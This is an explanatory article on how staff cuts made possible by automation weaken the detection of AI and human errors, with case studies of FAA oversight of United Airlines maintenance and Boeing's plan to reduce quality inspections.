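# How Staffing Cuts Made Possible by Automation Affect the Ability to Catch AI Errors

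## How staffing cuts can remove the people who notice errors

Automation transfers tasks from people to machines or software. Organizations usually adopt it to get the same work done with fewer people, and artificial intelligence (AI) has extended it from factories and control rooms to reading X-rays, reviewing videos and answering customers. All these systems make mistakes. Whether anyone catches them depends on how many people still look at the work and what those people still know how to do.

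Someone who does a job by hand also notices errors along the way. A clerk who handles insurance claims, for example, decides so many a day and in doing so spots a repair bill that a garage has sent twice, or an accident date that falls before the policy began. The decisions have a target and a unit cost, but the noticing usually has neither because nobody assigned it. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a decision procedure from the AI lab of the bank Santander, points out that the standard business case for automation covers cost per transaction, processing time and error rates. It omits the knowledge that experienced staff never wrote down, and the spare human capacity that cushions a failure of the AI. The error rate measures how often a system gets claims wrong, but it doesn't count the mistakes that clerks used to stop before a customer saw them.

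The insurer risks losing verification capacity, a term from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) for the ability of its people to detect a specified kind of error without help from the automated system. The kind of error must be specified because a clerk who never misses a duplicate bill may be unable to spot forged signatures. Verification capacity differs from oversight headcount, which is the number of staff whose paid time the organization reserves for checking automated work. An insurer can lose much of its verification capacity while its oversight headcount stays at zero, because the clerks who left were never formally assigned to check automated work.

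### Bainbridge and the ironies of automation

The concern goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks. Designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Operators take over badly because skills fade without use. An expert who has spent months watching a screen may handle the controls like a novice when something is already wrong with the plant. Drawing on vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. Operators also have no good standard for checking the work of a computer that the company installed because it does the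 job better than they do. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

The paper bases its argument on earlier experiments and examples, and does not measure the effects of any staffing cut. But the mechanisms it describes explain several ways a cut can do damage.

### How a cut lowers the detection rate

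A check's detection rate is the share of real errors it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct cases it wrongly flags. Neither rate is very informative alone, since an inspector who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, by Judi See, describes an experiment in which 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons industry examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts and 35% of the good ones. At those rates, inspectors checking a batch of 1,000 parts with ten defective ones would catch eight or nine of the ten and reject almost 350 good parts.

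A staffing cut can lower error detection most directly by reducing the number of times each case is reviewed. A second check is an inspection of finished work by someone other than the person or system that did it. If an insurer eliminates the job of a supervisor who rereads every large claim, those claims immediately lose their second check.

A less visible loss for the insurer is incidental detection, which is noticing a fault one was not assigned to look for while doing other work. A clerk entering addresses may see that three unrelated claims arrived in the same handwriting. Bainbridge observed that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they look at to control the plant, but may be poor at noticing changes in the others. This kind of detection depends on doing the task, so a person who no longer does the task no longer provides it. Great Circle, a consultancy on software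 incidents, reports from practice, without measurements, that engineers who deploy and repair a system themselves learn what it looks like when it is working normally, and lose that sense once AI tools do the routine work. An organization also cannot assume that the AI will notice these faults instead. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that, when given a narrow task, leave out safety-critical signals they could otherwise report, and warns that the person reading the output may not recover what the model omitted.

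The remaining staff also have more to check. If ten clerks each handled 50 claims a day, and four of them now check all 500 after a machine has processed them, the time for each claim drops from nearly ten minutes to under four. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) stop paying close attention when they must approve one step after another.

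Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, including its omissions, without enough scrutiny. For example, a clerk might approve a claim that the system has marked "valid" without opening the invoice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, so the figures do not carry over directly to a clinic. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals, which found that correct AI advice helped greatly but wrong advice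 pushed accuracy below the unaided level. Automation bias also occurs in fully staffed offices, but a staffing cut makes it more dangerous by removing the colleague who would have read the claim without seeing the system's answer.

Other losses take years, such as the loss of fallback skill, which is a worker's ability to do the task unaided when the automated system fails. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, suggests that a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writing none may lose the sense of which clauses a contract needs. Researchers have measured a fall in doctors' unaided detection after AI was introduced, though Gan and Gan caution that the evidence does not isolate the cause. Lost skill and automation bias both lead to missed errors, but they need different remedies. Hiding the AI's answer may restore the judgment of a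 checker who was deferring to it, but it will not help one who can no longer do the task.

Staffing cuts can also keep new checkers from being trained. An insurer that automates its simple claims has no reason to hire trainees for them, and some years later it has nobody who learned on simple claims what a normal one looks like. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) raises this possibility for any task that takes a long time to master. Bainbridge anticipated the problem in 1983, when former manual operators were monitoring automated plants and the new systems were "riding on their skills". Good results soon after a cut may therefore reflect training that the organization has stopped providing. An organization cannot train new checkers in time once a failure starts, which is the argument for holding verification capacity in reserve. Economic models suggest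 that even a well-run organization may hold too little.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose 1,000 errors enter a process and one checker catches 80% of them, so 200 get through. If a second checker also catches 80%, and the two checkers' misses are independent, the second catches 160 of those 200 and 40 get through. Removing the second checker then multiplies the escaped errors by five, even though the remaining checker works as well as before.

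That result leans heavily on independence, and real checkers are seldom independent, if only because a smudged scan is hard for everybody. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, who study pairs of AI language models judging the same claims, set out the general formula. If the checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

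p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two checkers who each miss 20%, this comes to 4% plus 16% times the correlation.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Effect of dropping one checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 5 times as many escape |
| 0.25 | 8% | 2.5 times as many |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.7 times as many |
| 1 (identical misses) | 20% | no change |

Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the text answers of paired models. At that level, two checkers that each catch 80% of errors would let through twice as many as they would if their misses were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. An organization that replaces a human second reader with another AI model should therefore expect less protection than the two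 detection rates suggest.

Two people checking the same work can also miss the same error, and thin staffing makes this more likely. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that in observational studies, nurses did the required check for between about half and almost all doses. They caution that a documented check is not necessarily independent, and list high workload and the lack of an available second nurse among the barriers. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnography of children's wards, traced "primed" checks, in which the second nurse already knows the first one's answer, partly to "a lack of people and time". Some nurses also thought an independent check was unnecessary for familiar drugs. A ward can therefore lose some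 of the protection of a second check even though the rule remains in place and the chart still carries two signatures.

The same table shows that removing a second checker does little harm if that person misses the same errors as the first. Second checks also add false alarms. If two independent inspectors each had the 35% false-alarm rate that See found, and either could reject a part, together they would reject about 58% of good parts.

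### The case for fewer checkers

Much of the research on human inspection supports automating it. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, reports error rates of 20% to 30% for most inspection tasks and says machines are faster and more accurate than people at repetitive measurement. It describes human detection as ineffective when a production line makes one defective item in a million. Human oversight in government is no better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that Green surveyed 41 policies requiring people to oversee algorithms and concluded that people largely cannot do what the policies require, and that the policies can lend legitimacy to flawed systems.

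A reliable machine also makes the checker's task harder, because it leaves few errors to find. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people became more inclined to answer that none was present, with no consistent loss in their ability to tell targets from background. This shift was larger when participants learned after each trial whether they had been right. Working inspectors seldom get such feedback, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem.

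A more accurate machine may also leave fewer errors in total. If clerks get 50 claims in 1,000 wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, ten wrong decisions reach customers. If a machine gets eight in 1,000 wrong and no one reviews its work, only eight reach customers, so they are better off even though the detection rate has dropped from 80% to zero.

This is a serious argument, and it holds as long as the machine makes no more than eight errors. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues warn that AI systems tend to fail in correlated ways when conditions are new or ambiguous, and that people provide a layer that fails differently. Even a poor inspector is useful, since the checker in the arithmetic above misses one error in five but stops the other four. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications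 in 6.5% of an AI's responses. They identified most of the fabrications, and doctor and AI together made fewer errors overall.

### Three questions to ask of each case

Establishing whether a particular cut did harm requires knowing whether the organization actually cut staff, rather than announcing a plan or moving people to other duties, and whether automation took over the work of the people it cut. It also requires knowing whether anyone measured errors before and after the cut against an independent standard.

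An independent standard is a way to establish the truth without relying on the machine or the remaining checkers. It might be a later diagnosis, a fresh inspection by a separate team, or a set of known errors that a tester plants among real cases to measure how many the checkers catch. Counts of reported faults are not an independent standard, because the people who leave are often the ones who reported the faults. An insurer that dismisses every clerk who used to spot duplicate bills will probably record fewer duplicate bills the following year, even if garages send as many as before.

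## Aircraft maintenance and inspection from a distance

In the United States, the law requires a second person to inspect a mechanic's work on an airliner if a mistake could endanger the aircraft, and an authorized person to sign the aircraft back into service. Inspectors from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national regulator, check that the airline follows these rules. Technology now lets some of these people examine an aircraft or a repair shop remotely. An audit of the FAA's work at United Airlines gives some idea of what people can miss when they inspect this way.

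### Who has to look at the work

eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, the US government's online text of the rules for airlines as of August 2026, obliges each airline to list the jobs that could cause a dangerous failure if someone did them badly or fitted the wrong part. Each job on the list needs a "required inspection", and nobody may inspect their own work. The law therefore insists on a second check, at least for the most critical items. It also shields the inspector from pressure to get a late aircraft back in the air. Only a supervisor in the inspection unit, or a manager in charge of both inspection and maintenance, may overrule the inspector's decision.

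The person doing a required inspection must also hold an airman certificate, a personal licence from the FAA, according to eCFR's *Certificate requirements*. Certificated repair stations outside the United States are exempt from that rule. Software cannot hold such a certificate, so an airline can give its inspectors better cameras but cannot replace them with cameras for these inspections.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), an authorized certificated mechanic or repairman must then sign an airworthiness release or a log entry. An online copy of the regulation that CustomsMobile checked in February 2026 shows no amendment since 2001. Among other things, the signature certifies that no *known* condition makes the aircraft unairworthy. If fewer people work around an aircraft, the airline may learn of fewer defects, and the mechanic can sign in good faith even if the aircraft has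 a defect that the airline doesn't know about.

The rules require competent personnel and an organization "adequate to perform the work," but they don't set a number of people. An airline could therefore keep every required inspection and signature but lose the incidental detection that came from a dozen mechanics walking past the same wing.

Twin-engined aircraft that fly far from any diversion airport have stricter rules, one of which addresses correlated errors. A mechanic who fits a seal wrongly on the left engine will probably fit it wrongly on the right one too, so the second engine offers little protection. An airline therefore normally may not work on two similar critical systems during the same maintenance visit if bad work could make them fail. If it can't avoid this, it must use a different technician for each system or have a second qualified person directly supervise the one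 technician. A qualified person must then test the result on the ground, and in flight where the airline's programme requires it.

### The United Airlines audit

In May 2024 the US Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General (2024) announced that it would examine how the FAA oversees maintenance at United. It had already audited the FAA's oversight of several other airlines. That March, a United plane had rolled off a runway in Houston, and the next day another had lost a tyre while taking off from San Francisco. Yamat (2026) describes both incidents in the Associated Press article *After United flights roll off tarmac, lose tires, audit finds FAA isn’t*. The audit ran until December 2025, and the report is dated 18 February 2026.

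The auditors focused on the FAA's certificate management office for United, the team of inspectors assigned to that airline. A third of its posts were vacant. Behm (2026), who was then running the inspector general's office, told Congress in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* that some FAA offices were ill-equipped to do their job because the agency had been unable to fill vacancies and plan for retirements.

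The clearest effect was a fall in the number of inspections. United sends some of its essential maintenance, which could endanger a flight if done badly, to 22 outside repair shops in the United States and abroad, and the FAA office is supposed to inspect them. AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA's Oversight of United's Maintenance Practices* reports the auditors' finding that the office failed to complete 8 of the 22 required inspections in fiscal year 2023 and 13 of the 22 in fiscal year 2024. Completed inspections therefore fell from 14 to 9. The auditors attributed the missed inspections to the unfilled posts.

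Shortages also changed how the office carried out the inspections it did complete. FAA policy is to postpone an inspection that staff cannot do on site, but inspectors told the auditors that their front-line managers had instructed them to do inspections "virtually" when the office lacked staff or travel money. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources 'Insufficient' to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) lists the travel budget among the resources that the auditors found insufficient, so filling the vacant posts would not have been enough for inspectors to do every inspection on site.

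*FAA Slammed in New Report That Found it Relied Upon ‘Virtual’ Inspections* (2026), a summary of the audit on the travel blog Paddle Your Own Kanoo, reports that in 2024 the office remotely conducted around 40% of the inspections of United's maintenance facilities that should have been on-site. The auditors reviewed 33 reports of virtual inspections, and in nearly half of them the inspector had marked at least 50% of the questions "not observable". If the reports were of similar length, inspectors left at least about a quarter of all the questions unanswered, and possibly far more.

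Inspectors cannot find faults in items they cannot see. Suppose an inspector in the hangar would catch 80% of the faults a checklist covers, and the faults are spread evenly across the list. If the same inspector works by video and cannot see half the items, the detection rate drops to 40%, even if the video shows the other half perfectly. The checklist also leaves out anything the inspector might have noticed on the way to an item, such as a misplaced tool.

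Inspectors can legitimately answer "not observable" in some circumstances. *DOT IG points out that 2 FAA MX inspectors not keeping up*, a blog post by the consultancy JDA Aviation Technology Solutions that reprints an *Aviation Week* article by Sean Broderick, gives the example of an inspector who has to evaluate a de-icing procedure in summer. The auditors called it improper to give the same answer for things an inspector could have seen by travelling to the site.

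#### How a partial inspection can pass for a full one

The FAA uses Risk Quantification Models to decide where to inspect next. Behm warns that virtual inspections could distort the results, because the models do not account for the uncertainty such inspections add.

An inspector might visit one repair shop, answer all 20 questions and find nothing wrong. At a second shop, an inspector working by video might answer ten questions, mark the rest "not observable" and also find nothing wrong. A model that ignores the difference could rank the two shops as equally safe, and the FAA would then have no particular reason to visit the second shop sooner. What the office failed to observe in one inspection would therefore also affect its later inspections.

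The FAA defended video inspections as a way to continue surveillance when resources were short. That is reasonable up to a point, since a video call that answers half the questions will find more than a visit that never happens. But a postponed inspection leaves a gap in the schedule that is attributed to a lack of resources, while a video inspection may be recorded as complete. A manager counting completed entries could then miss the shortage, because the office would appear to be keeping up with its work.

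#### Enough inspectors on paper

Shepardson reported for Reuters that the office had four inspectors for about 521 Boeing 737s, more than half of United's fleet, and three for its 53 Boeing 767s. That is roughly 130 aircraft per 737 inspector and 18 per 767 inspector. The 737 team met the FAA's staffing rules, but the auditors judged that it could not do all the surveillance the fleet required. They also found that only two inspectors oversaw an operation handling more than 2,000 engines, and that one of them was due to retire in 2026.

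To cover the 737s, the FAA borrowed inspectors assigned to other aircraft. But managers in the office told the auditors that the 737 is "very different than other aircraft series", especially in its electronics, and that it has the most unplanned events. An inspector who knows the 767 well may therefore be much less able to verify work on a 737, and the office's total headcount would not show this.

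The shortage also changed how the inspectors spent their time. They gave priority to investigations, accidents and incidents, then to surveillance, and did certification work only if time permitted. That order seems reasonable, since an engine failure needs immediate attention. But it meant that routine surveillance, which is how inspectors find undiscovered problems, came second to investigating problems that were already known.

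Better access to data might have made up for some of the missing visits. United, like other airlines, keeps records of hazards and risk assessments in its safety management system. FAA inspectors are allowed to request these records under certain conditions, but some didn't seem to know this. Inspectors told the auditors that United did not allow remote access to the records. It would show parts of them in virtual meetings, where inspectors could take notes but not screenshots, or let inspectors read them under supervision at a United site. Airlines are wary of handing over such records because freedom-of-information law does not automatically exempt the records from disclosure.

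#### How far the audit bears on automation

These inspectors' posts were vacant, not eliminated by automation, and a person still judged the pictures sent over the video link. The case is therefore not direct evidence about an organization that buys an automated system and dismisses its checkers.

The audit also does not show that more defects got through. Missed inspections and unanswered questions are signs of weaker checking, but neither is a count of missed defects. The incidents at United don't show it either, because they were part of the reason the inspector general chose United. An auditor who picks an airline after a run of incidents will find incidents there whether or not the regulator is short of staff. In October 2024 the FAA finished its own review of United and reported no significant safety issues. That is some evidence of safety, but the auditors went on to criticize the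 FAA's inspections, so its review is not an independent standard.

Some of the weaknesses might also have existed with full staffing. Behm describes several audits of airline maintenance oversight in which FAA inspectors had trouble spotting systemic hazards, and says inspectors miss chances to find root causes when they do not consistently check past data for recurring violations. At the office overseeing SkyWest, a regional airline, turnover among managers led to a loss of institutional knowledge and delays in resolving violations, partly because the FAA had no formal process for handing over the work.

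The audit is good evidence for the narrower point that when an inspection office ran short of staff and travel money, its managers replaced visits with remote viewing, which left large gaps in the inspections. An organization that had cut the posts on purpose would face the same pressure to do this.

The auditors made six recommendations. They asked the FAA to:

- set a policy for deciding when to postpone an inspection
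- re-evaluate its staffing rules, taking fleet size into account
- commission an independent survey of workload and culture in the United office
- carry out a plan to fill the staffing gaps
- teach inspectors how the law protects airlines' safety data
- analyse trends in the questions that inspectors mark "not observable"

Gizmodo's *Watchdog Says FAA Lacks Resources to Properly Oversee United Airlines* reports that the FAA agreed with five of the six recommendations and partly agreed with the one about postponement, arguing that it already had such guidance but could make it clearer. The FAA promised to finish the work by the end of December 2026. Analysing the "not observable" answers would probably require the least work of the six, since inspectors already record them, and it would show the FAA what has been going unchecked.

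### What drones and sensors can see

After a lightning strike, Delta Air Lines can send a drone around the aircraft to photograph the outside. Capturing the images takes about 90 minutes, and technicians still assess them.

Delta chose pictures suited to finding lightning damage. Lightning can leave small burns and pits anywhere on the skin of an aircraft, including the top of the fuselage and the tail, where a person needs a lift or a platform to get close. A drone can photograph these places systematically, and the airline can keep the images, enlarge them and show them to a colleague who hasn't heard the first technician's opinion. That would be a more independent second check than two mechanics looking at the same mark from the same platform. The FAA's virtual inspections did not match the view to the task in this way, because inspectors were trying to answer questions written for someone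 on site.

A technician at the aircraft can press on a panel to feel whether it gives, smell fuel, or notice a puddle under the landing gear while checking for lightning damage. A technician looking at a screen sees only what the camera captures. If the drone replaces an hour of inspection from a lift, the airline may catch fewer of these incidental problems even though it has kept every technician.

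The ninety-minute figure measures speed, not the detection rate. To measure the detection rate, an airline could take aircraft whose strike damage it has already mapped in detail, have one group of technicians inspect them by hand and another inspect the images, and count how much of the damage each group finds and how often each flags harmless marks. Seeding errors would also be fairly easy, since a tester could slip images of known damage into a technician's queue.

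Boeing's sensor-based service goes a step further by entirely replacing some fixed-interval inspections with data from sensors on the aircraft. In a fixed-interval inspection, a mechanic opens a compartment after a set number of flights or hours, whether or not anything is wrong. A sensor may well be better than a mechanic at finding the fault it measures, because it takes readings between visits and can pick up a slow drift in temperature or pressure that a mechanic who comes by every few months would never see.

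A mechanic who opens a compartment to check a valve may also find a chafed wire next to it. Suppose an airline opens a compartment 100 times a year, and on five of those visits the mechanic finds an unrelated problem. If sensors make 80 of the visits unnecessary, the airline should expect to miss about four of those five problems. Its records on the valve would look as good as before or better. Nobody would record the chafed wires until something failed or somebody opened the compartment for another reason.

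A good counterargument is that opening up equipment can damage it. A mechanic can leave a connector loose or trap a cable, and the limits on working on two engines in one visit exist because maintenance sometimes introduces faults. Fewer visits reduce this risk. Whether the airline benefits overall depends on how many unrelated faults its mechanics find during visits and how many faults they cause, so it would need to record both before it stops the visits.

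Under the US rules for long-range flights by twin-engined aircraft, sensor data supplement inspections by people and do not replace them. An airline must monitor the condition of the engines to detect deterioration early, and it must track how much oil they use. With some exceptions, it must also have the aircraft checked immediately before each such flight. The check includes an inspection of the interior and exterior, and a qualified person must sign for it.

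The same rules limit how often engines may shut down in flight, but shutdowns are so rare that a fleet can stay within the limit for a year even after its maintenance gets worse. For the longest diversion times, the limit is 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours over 12 months, or one per 50,000 hours. An airline that exceeds it must review its operations for common causes. Suppose a fleet logs 200,000 engine hours a year, which makes its limit four shutdowns, and it normally has two. If poorer maintenance doubled the average to four, and shutdowns happened independently of one another, the fleet would still stay within the limit in about 63% of years. An airline that reduces its checking therefore needs to measure detection directly rather than infer it from accidents.

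### Replacing a mechanic takes about two years

An airline with too few mechanics cannot fix the shortage quickly. The US Government Accountability Office's *High School Aviation Maintenance Programs* (September 2026) puts the usual course at an FAA-certificated school at about 21 months. People who learn on the job need at least 18 months of practical experience to take the FAA's tests for either the body of the aircraft or its engines, and 30 months for both. Nearly seven in ten new mechanics in 2025 came through a certificated school. These times cover only the basic certificate, and an airline must separately train and authorize the people it uses for required inspections.

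Federal figures do not establish a shortage of aircraft mechanics, although government and industry have long worried about one because of retirements, people leaving the trade and growing demand for air travel. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 11,300 openings a year through 2034, and the FAA issued more than 11,100 new certificates in 2025, nearly double the number in 2016. But not everyone with a certificate repairs aircraft. Some 331,000 people held one in 2025, while the bureau counted 139,400 aircraft mechanics and technicians at work in 2024. The FAA does not track how many certificate holders work in aviation maintenance.

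Airlines worried about a shortage of mechanics have a reason to buy drones and sensors other than cutting staff. A drone that saves several hours of inspection on a lift can let the same mechanics look after more aircraft. Their capacity to verify the results need not fall, provided they still spend enough time working hands-on with the aircraft to keep their skills and notice what the cameras miss.

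Training more mechanics also depends on having experienced ones. Certificated schools must employ instructors who are certificated mechanics or otherwise qualified in what they teach, with at most 25 students per instructor in workshop classes. Trainees who learn on the job need someone there to learn from. Airlines that let too many experienced mechanics go would also lose people who could have trained the replacements.

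## Boeing's plan to cut 900 quality inspectors

Aircraft factories depend on second checks as much as airlines do. At Boeing's plants around Puget Sound in Washington state, quality inspectors who work separately from the mechanics check wiring connections, drilled holes and the tightness of nuts, and look for debris in spaces about to be closed up. In late 2018 Boeing told the inspectors' union that it planned to eliminate thousands of these checks and, over two years, about 900 inspector jobs. Unlike the FAA, which had vacancies at its United office, Boeing intended to have fewer inspectors. It expected better tools and simpler tasks to make many of the inspections unnecessary.

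The idea that builders should check their own work was an old one. Boeing (2025), in a short history of its quality work, says that shop employees did most of the checking until the 1940s and that it formed its first quality department by 1944. The law gives a manufacturer more freedom than the maintenance sign-off rules give an airline. A manufacturer writes its own inspection procedures and must follow them once the FAA approves them.

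### How a measuring tool replaced an inspection

Boeing called the programme "Quality Transformation" and the part that removed inspections "Verification Optimization". Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, a vice president of quality who had come from the car industry, championed the programme. According to the Bend Bulletin's *Boeing overhauls quality controls* (2019), Boeing planned to cut about 450 inspector posts in 2019 and potentially a similar number in 2020, out of just over 3,000 in the region. It also planned to redesign parts and reorder tasks so that mechanics were less likely to make mistakes.

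Boeing demonstrated the approach on the 787, where the wing joins the fuselage. Thick metal plates lock the two together, but small gaps remain between the plates and the fuselage. Mechanics fill these gaps with thin, custom-made pieces called shims, which reduce stress on the airframe in flight. With the new tool, a mechanic slides an electronic ribbon into the gaps and measures them at each of 120 bolts. The tool sends the readings by Bluetooth to Boeing's computers, and Boeing makes a shim for each position. The tool halved the work, and Boeing considered it accurate enough to drop the quality inspection.

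The tool removes two common sources of error, misreading a gauge and writing down the wrong number. But a mechanic can still measure correctly and then use the wrong shim or put it in the wrong place, which an inspector at the join could have seen. *Boeing braces for battle—with its own union* (Tully, 2024) reports that the programme ended in-person checks on the vast majority of shimming across all Boeing's aircraft programmes. Mechanics instead sent the inspectors data on the gaps and the tools used, so the inspectors, like the FAA inspectors working by video, could verify only what someone else had chosen to send them.

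### Checking one part in 100

For other work, Boeing wanted to replace full inspection with sampling. Gonzalez-Beltran said inspectors would check one part in every 100 or 1,000.

Checking a sample of parts shows a factory how often its process goes wrong, so that it can fix the process, but the other parts go onto the aircraft unchecked. Full inspection is meant to find each faulty part. Suppose mechanics fit 10,000 parts and get 100 wrong. Inspectors who check every part and catch 87% of faults will find 87 of the 100. If they check one part in 100, they will probably find one.

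Sampling also delays the discovery of a problem. If inspectors pick one part in 100 at random, the factory will on average have made about 100 faulty parts by the time one turns up in the sample, and if they pick one in 1,000, about 1,000. When faults are rarer, the factory takes longer to reach that number.

A car plant repeats the same task many times a day, so checking one in 100 gives results quickly. Boeing's mechanics were finishing a 777 every six working days. For a task done once per aircraft, checking one in 100 would mean one inspection every 600 working days, or more than two years. That ratio makes more sense for work such as drilling, which mechanics repeat many times on each aircraft.

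### "At best 87 percent effective"

Gonzalez-Beltran's main evidence against the existing system was a Boeing figure that inspections were "at best 87 percent effective" in spotting defects. If that means inspectors caught up to 87% of defects, they were doing well compared with the 20% to 30% error rate that See and colleagues give as usual for inspection. The Bend Bulletin article does not explain how Boeing calculated the figure or whether it checked the inspections against an independent standard.

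The figure is also a weak argument for removing inspectors. If mechanics make 100 mistakes and inspectors catch 87, 13 escape. Without inspectors, mechanics would have to make 87% fewer mistakes to keep that number at 13. An internal Boeing chart showed that recorded defects per aircraft fell by 20% overall between 2017 and 2018, with only the 767 getting slightly worse. If mechanics made 20% fewer mistakes, 80 would still escape.

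That comparison is somewhat unfair to Boeing. The chart covered whole aircraft, while Boeing told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that it would drop second inspections only for "stable" processes and keep them for critical safety operations. Later tests on the assembly line also catch some mistakes. The ribbon may well have cut measurement errors by 87% or more. But for each inspection it removed, Boeing would have needed to show that errors had fallen by that much or that later tests would catch the extra ones.

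Boeing's better argument was that inspections take time. A mechanic who finishes a job has to wait for an inspector before moving on, and internal talking points for managers listed ending this wait as a benefit. The union counted 14,300 inspections on each 737 MAX in 2017. If each one kept a mechanic waiting for one minute, the waits would total almost 240 hours per aircraft.

Gonzalez-Beltran also argued that mechanics had come to depend on a second person to find their mistakes. The FAA later found an example when it audited 737 production in early 2024. *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), by staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, quotes an audit finding about a mechanic who could not take a required measurement but marked the job complete anyway because it "gets checked at the final door check".

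Another mechanic in the same audit measured a gap with a one-inch piece of a ruler that he kept in his wallet. Nobody had calibrated or authorized it, and he had used it for at least three years. An inspector told the FAA that he had seen the mechanic use it, and a second check adds little protection when the inspector accepts the same bad method as the mechanic.

### The union's objections and a failed audit

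The inspectors belonged to District 751 of the International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers (IAM). The union told GeekWire that Boeing had not shown it any study proving the processes were stable enough to go without inspection. The union expected mistakes to move down the assembly line, where mechanics would have to fix them out of sequence and at greater cost.

The union also distrusted Boeing's defect counts. At a union meeting in December 2018, several inspectors said managers had pressed them to have defects fixed without writing them up. Leaving defects out of the records makes a process look stable, which Boeing could then use as grounds for removing the inspection. The FAA substantiated one such complaint at an electrical workshop in Everett, where inspectors had given final acceptance to work that employees later repaired without a record. The agency had upheld a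 similar complaint before. Gonzalez-Beltran called these isolated cases. The union was defending its members' jobs and had no independent count of defects, but the FAA's findings give some support to its complaint about the records.

That same month, one of Boeing's own audits missed its target. Gates's *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts* describes Process Monitoring, in which auditors from a separate department watch randomly selected jobs as mechanics do them. As long as mechanics do enough of these jobs correctly, Boeing needs fewer inspections of that type of work.

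The audit covered "Bond and Ground" work on the 747, 767 and 777. This work gives static electricity and lightning a safe path out through the metal airframe. A badly grounded component can explode or start a fire if lightning hits it. Auditors watched 1,200 of the 60,000 such jobs in the last three months of 2018. Mechanics did 93% of the 1,200 properly, below the 95% Boeing required. With a random sample of that size, chance would rarely move the result by more than about 1.5 percentage points, so the rate across all 60,000 jobs was probably below 95% too.

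Boeing's spokesman said the system had "worked as designed" because it had revealed a problem. That is true, and a fair defence of sampling. But if the error rate in the audited sample held across all 60,000 jobs, mechanics did about 4,200 wrongly, and the auditors saw only 84. Only later checks could have caught the rest. Even the 95% target would have allowed 3,000 faulty jobs. The true number may have been higher than 4,200, since people tend to take more care when an auditor is watching.

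Boeing's rules then required inspectors to resume checking this work after completion until ten consecutive aircraft met the standard. Gates expected that to take months. This safeguard works only if the factory still employs enough people who know how to inspect grounding. Boeing therefore needed to keep inspectors in reserve for a system meant to let it manage with fewer.

### How many posts went, and which inspections came back

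Accounts of the job cuts conflict. Senator Cantwell's office (2024) wrote to the FAA that the programme eliminated 900 inspector positions, and the Senate subcommittee's staff wrote that Boeing appeared to have eliminated 900 inspectors in 2019 and 2020. Boeing said in January 2024 that it "did not reduce these (900) inspector roles", and *Boeing to add more inspectors and let airlines oversee factory work* (Gates, 2024) also reports that Boeing never carried out the planned cut. But in an undated statement, the IAM celebrated the recall of "many of our laid-off inspectors". Most likely, Boeing laid off some inspectors and later brought many of them back, without ever making the full cut. By 2024 it had about 3,600 inspectors, 20% more than at its pre-pandemic peak.

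The removal of inspections is better documented, and it began before the announcement. The union told Tully that Boeing removed 3,200 inspections from each 737 MAX between 2017 and 2019, reducing the total from 14,300 to around 11,000. *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee’s Inquiry into Boeing’s Safety and Quality Practices* (2024), an earlier memo by the staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, traces the FAA's objections back to 2016. That year the FAA challenged a policy that let manufacturing technicians accept certain functional tests without the authority to do so. The FAA sent three more letters about inspections in November 2017.

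In April 2019 Boeing agreed to let a union committee review every work package from which it had removed inspections or proposed to remove them. If the committee could show that a change hurt quality, Boeing would restore the inspection. Boeing says that in 2019 and 2020 it brought back inspections of close-tolerance holes, which hold the rivets joining parts of the aircraft's skin. The union says these holes number in the thousands.

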